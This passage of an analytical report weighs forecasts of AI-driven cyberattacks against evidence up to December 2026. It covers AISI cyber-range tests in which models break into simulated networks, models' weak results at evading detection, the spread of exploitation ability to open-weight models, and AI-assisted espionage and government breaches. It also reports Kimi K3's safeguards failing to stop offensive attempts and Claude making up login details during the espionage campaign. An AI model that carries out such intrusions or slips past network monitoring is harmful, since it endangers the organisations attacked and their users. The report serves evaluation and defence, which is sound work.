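The briefing's main evidence is about the speed of exploitation, but it concedes that faster exploitation has not yet produced proportionally more damage. If the time to exploit fell from 23 days to nine hours, it shrank by a factor of about 60, and nobody has reported losses growing nearly that much. Something other than speed must limit the harm attackers do. For example, they may lack the people to turn access into money, or stolen passwords may already give them as much access as they can use. In either case, a company that judged its risk by the Zero Day Clock alone would overestimate it.

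The briefing also listed both hype and the dismissal of the threat as hype among the risks. A CISO who believes every announcement may spend the year's budget on the wrong emergency, while ignoring them all may mean discovering too late that the patching process is too slow. The briefing acknowledged that its timetable was aggressive and that some organisations would not have the money or staff to follow it.

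They were less careful when they compared the task to Y2K, the effort to fix computers that could not handle dates after 1999. Y2K had a fixed deadline and no opponent, whereas attackers can adapt to defenses and the work of stopping them has no end date.

### Evron in July 2026

CyCognito published *Life Finds a Way* (2026), an interview with Evron, on 15 July, three months after the briefing. CyCognito sells tools that find a company's exposed systems, and its chief executive, Rob Gurzeev, conducted the interview. Evron said that much of the talk about Mythos was marketing and hype but that "the truth is bigger than the hype". He saw the model as only a name for two or three years of research into finding vulnerabilities with AI. He still thought that attackers had had their singularity moment and defenders had not.

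Evron went well beyond the briefing when he said that companies could once assume between one and four huge zero-day incidents a year but should now expect them every day. Taken literally, that is at least a 90-fold increase. He was more careful about what AI could do, saying that finding flaws had become "close to trivial" but that verifying them and working out whether they could be exploited were separate problems.

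Gurzeev raised the same puzzle as the briefing. His company's AI could break into some live systems for ten dollars, and he found it "wild" that there were not a thousand times more breaches. He added that he had said the same thing five and ten years earlier, which suggests that something other than the cost of breaking in had long been the main limit on crime.

Evron was optimistic about the long run. He expected AI to write more secure code and thought the industry would get past its old vulnerabilities. Gurzeev agreed that security would improve in time but doubted that the average program was becoming safer yet, because so many people with little understanding of software were now producing it.

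Evron said he was good at predicting the next six months, but he had not foreseen OpenClaw, an insecure AI agent that by his account gained 1.5 million users within a day or two. He warned that any prediction he made could be irrelevant within a month.

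## The forecasts against the evidence to December 2026

The August 2025 post by Adkins and Evron put the danger point at about the end of February 2026, but that month passed without a collapse. When Evron's group published its briefing in April, it was still telling companies how to prepare for the danger, and it conceded that faster exploitation had not brought proportionally more damage. The post was wrong if read as a forecast that defence would break. It said only that AI "could" do this, but such a loose claim deserves little credit if defence breaks later. The deadline also meant less than it seemed to, since Adkins and Evron admitted that the timeline was arbitrary, according to *AI at the Gates*, an article on Techstrong.ai.

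The briefing gave a milder version of the forecast, which dated it to September 2025 and predicted autonomous discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities in about six months. This version is much easier to satisfy, because a laboratory can demonstrate autonomous exploitation on a test machine without anybody's defences failing, and because the later start extends the deadline to the end of March 2026. It did much better than the original.

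### Finding and exploiting flaws

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. Maintainers of such software had long complained about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist, and in January curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports because so many were worthless. By the spring Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, were both saying that AI-assisted reports now described real flaws. Their word is better evidence than Anthropic's count, since maintainers lose time on every false report and have no reason to exaggerate what the tools can do.

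Exploitation took a little longer. Opus 4.6 could hardly ever turn a Firefox flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic announced Mythos, which could, on 7 April, a week after the extended deadline. The company must have been running the model before then, so the milder forecast was right to within weeks.

The pace surprised professional evaluators as well. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow nearly threefold at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second.

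AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. One of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, roughly 20 hours' work for an expert. The first version of Mythos finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version finished it in six of ten attempts and also completed an industrial control range, which no earlier model had passed, in three of ten.

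The Last Ones is a small, weakly defended network with an attack path that its designers planted. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted path. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

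Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and no security team was watching the network. The last is probably the most important. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes a set of small challenges sorted by skill. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 per cent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In evading detection it averaged 52 per cent, against 51 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By this measure the models have improved least at evasion, which was not needed in AISI's test, and a company that watches its network closely may still have a fair chance of catching them.

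Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Before the model's release, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that the model would reach its "Critical" threshold. A model can reach that threshold by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Whether the break-ins at Zero Energy meet that description depends on how much protection makes a target "hardened", since the network is well defended only by comparison with The Last Ones.

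Few informed critics still argue that the technology does not work. Michał Zalewski (known online as lcamtuf) wrote American Fuzzy Lop, the standard tool for fuzzing. In *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf*, a June 2026 episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Zalewski called language models a fundamental shift and advised security people to use them. But Zalewski thought the flaws they had found so far were of the same kinds as before and in the same sort of software, some of which had always had many flaws.

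One of the hosts was less sure that this would last. When attackers learned SQL injection, which means typing database commands into a web form so that the site executes them, sites that had seemed safe became easy to break into within a couple of months. The host thought there might be other weaknesses that experts understand in theory but have never had time to turn into practical attacks, and that AI gives them that time. Zalewski could not rule this out but thought it would need further breakthroughs.

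Another doubt is how many of the new flaws matter. *The Vuln Surge is Coming*, a Security Boulevard column about the April briefing, names Evron and praises the work as serious and calm. The columnist has seen estimates that more than 97 per cent of vulnerabilities are harmless in practice, often because an attacker cannot reach the faulty code, but thinks the briefing pays too little attention to what happens if AI raises the exploitable share from 3 to 10 per cent. If researchers used to find 1,000 flaws in some set of programs, 30 would have been exploitable at the lower rate. If AI finds 10,000 and 10 per cent are exploitable, that number rises to 1,000.

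The 10 per cent is only an illustration. AI cannot make unreachable code reachable, but it can show that a flaw everyone had dismissed becomes dangerous when combined with three others, as Mythos did with its browser exploit. The share could therefore rise somewhat, though nobody has measured by how much.

### Attacks on real organisations

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

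Outside researchers objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that let other defenders check the claim and search for the same intruder. Anthropic itself reported that the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, and that Claude sometimes made up login details or presented public information as secret. These points are a good reason to distrust the 80 to 90 per cent figure, which nobody outside the company could check, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the campaign took place, because Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a story in which its own product was used to attack people.

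A second case began in December 2025, when an attacker used AI models, including Claude, to breach nine Mexican government agencies. This fell within the six months that Adkins and Evron had named. It also fits the argument they later made with Schneier, that an agent does not need to be brilliant if it lets one person attack many targets. But the August post had warned about defence in general, and this was a serious failure at only nine agencies.

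The security company Sophos found in 2026 that AI was changing the speed of intrusions more than the way they work. An intruder still needs a way in, then wider access, then something worth stealing or encrypting. If that is right, the familiar defences still work, but people have less time to use them. The consequences could still be large, because a security team that reviews its alerts every morning can stop an intrusion that takes three days but will miss one that is over in three hours.

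Zalewski's main objection, made on the podcast, was that zero-days were "generally not how enterprises get popped", so having five times as many would not change much. Zalewski said companies get breached through more basic problems: they don't know what machines they own, they run software that is five years out of date, and their employees make mistakes. Zalewski also thought Bitcoin had changed corporate security more than anything researchers present at conferences, because it let ransomware gangs collect large payments. The hosts largely agreed that a shortage of zero-days had never held attackers back, but one worried that gangs now running tech-support scams might find AI-driven exploitation profitable.

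This is a strong argument against treating a count of new vulnerabilities as a measure of danger. It works less well against Evron's claims about known flaws, because attackers who can build exploits in hours can use them on old, unpatched software. Zalewski accepts that it is now practical for attackers to try every way into a company. In the podcast conversation, which never mentions Evron, Zalewski also expects AI to bring the industry a day of reckoning, though not through vulnerabilities. One example was spear phishing, where writing a convincing message is far easier than reliably stopping it. Browser makers, by contrast, can run the same flaw-finding tools as their attackers.

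Zero Day Clock's *The Collapse* quotes Adkins and Evron and adds a statistic from the security company VulnCheck, that attackers used 28.3 per cent of exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours of disclosure. VulnCheck had reported that figure for the first quarter of 2025, before the August warning, so it shows that fast exploitation was already common but cannot show that the forecast came true. Like the clock's own average, the figure leaves out flaws that nobody has exploited.

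### How far the ability has spread

The briefing's clearest success was its April 2026 prediction that other leading companies would match Mythos within months. OpenAI did so that same month with GPT-5.5, which finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

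Whether small models could already do the same work was more contentious. AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, gave small, cheap models, several of them open-weight, the code containing some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models it tried recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. But the test left out the hardest part of the job, because AISLE had already chosen the right piece of code. Someone searching a whole operating system has to find that piece among millions of lines and discard the false alarms from the rest. AISLE replies that good software around a small model can do much of this searching. That may be true, but the test does not prove it. If it is true, keeping the best models private protects people less than Anthropic hoped.

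The more important forecast was that open-weight models would reach Mythos's level between October 2026 and April 2027. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Adding that lag to the date Mythos was announced gives August to November 2026, slightly earlier than the briefing's window. AISI warned against extrapolating this way because its comparison covered models from before the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

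Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, gives some idea of how hard that jump was to copy. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They gave the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Most capable US models |
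|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, tasks where the model could run its own code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 |

ExploitBench gives a model a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a US average of 76 per cent.

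On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 was not far behind the original Mythos. It finished one attempt in ten and Mythos finished three in ten, a difference that could easily be luck. Kimi K3 was much further behind in exploitation, where it never achieved full control on any task. A model can therefore be good at moving through a weak network and still be unable to write the exploits that made Mythos alarming. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting offensive operations during the tests.

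Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before releasing it, amid fears of AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company did this by removing material on hacking from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, still far above its predecessor's 33 per cent. The weights became public on 4 November.

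Those scores do not show that K3.1 Pro matches Mythos on any common test. The predecessor's score of 33 per cent is close to the 32 per cent Kimi K3 scored on ExploitBench, so Moonshot may have used that benchmark. If it did, K3.1 Pro has passed the summer average of the leading American models, and the forecast came true early in its window. If Moonshot used an easier test, the comparison is of little use. The forecast remains open until April 2027, but the rise from 33 to 81 per cent in about three months makes it look more likely than it did in July.

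The spread of attacks depends as much on cost as on ability. AISI put the cost of a full-length run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two being Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's model was much less capable, but at that price an attacker can afford many failures. Schneier went further in July, writing in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that most current AI systems could carry out cyberattacks automatically, and that skilled users would get better results. That is close to Evron's remark about "your family at home". Results on The Last Ones support that view only for users who already have access to a weakly defended network.

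### Whether defence broke

The US National Academies' rapid review *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, published in June 2026, found no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI performs attack or defence, or for tracking changes over time. It does not mention Evron, but its near-term outlook is broadly similar to Evron's. It predicts that AI will favour attackers at first, because AI can easily speed up finding a flaw, writing an exploit and deceiving an employee. Defenders have to coordinate several teams and keep systems running, which is harder to speed up.

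The authors think defenders could gain a lasting advantage in the longer term, since they can see far more of their own systems than an attacker can. Paul England, one of the authors, called the long-term outlook "cautiously optimistic" in Galvin (2026), *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*. They do not predict that defence will fail by a given date, and their reasoning does not depend on it failing by then.

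Schneier's position in April was also more open than the one in the August post. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, published on Schneier on Security, listed five unknowns that would decide the contest between attackers and defenders, including how quickly AI can produce reliable patches and how quickly customers can install them. Schneier argued that defenders would have the advantage if AI could test a patch on a copy of the company's network. Old devices with no security team, such as cameras and industrial controllers, would remain exposed either way.

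The clearest strain so far is on the people who fix software. One speaker on the podcast with Zalewski calculated that Chrome, with about 20 million lines of C++, would have 20,000 serious flaws at a rate of one per thousand lines. If AI found ten a day, the engineers would be busy for years. They can't ignore the reports, because it is hard to tell which flaws an attacker could use. This supports the briefing's prediction that patches would arrive faster than teams could cope with. The Security Boulevard columnist expects that some products and even some companies will not survive the work.

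Hurried repairs can also cause outages. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 on a week of outages that hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, while a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, although the week resembled what Adkins and Evron had warned about. Microsoft also said AI did not cause its outage.
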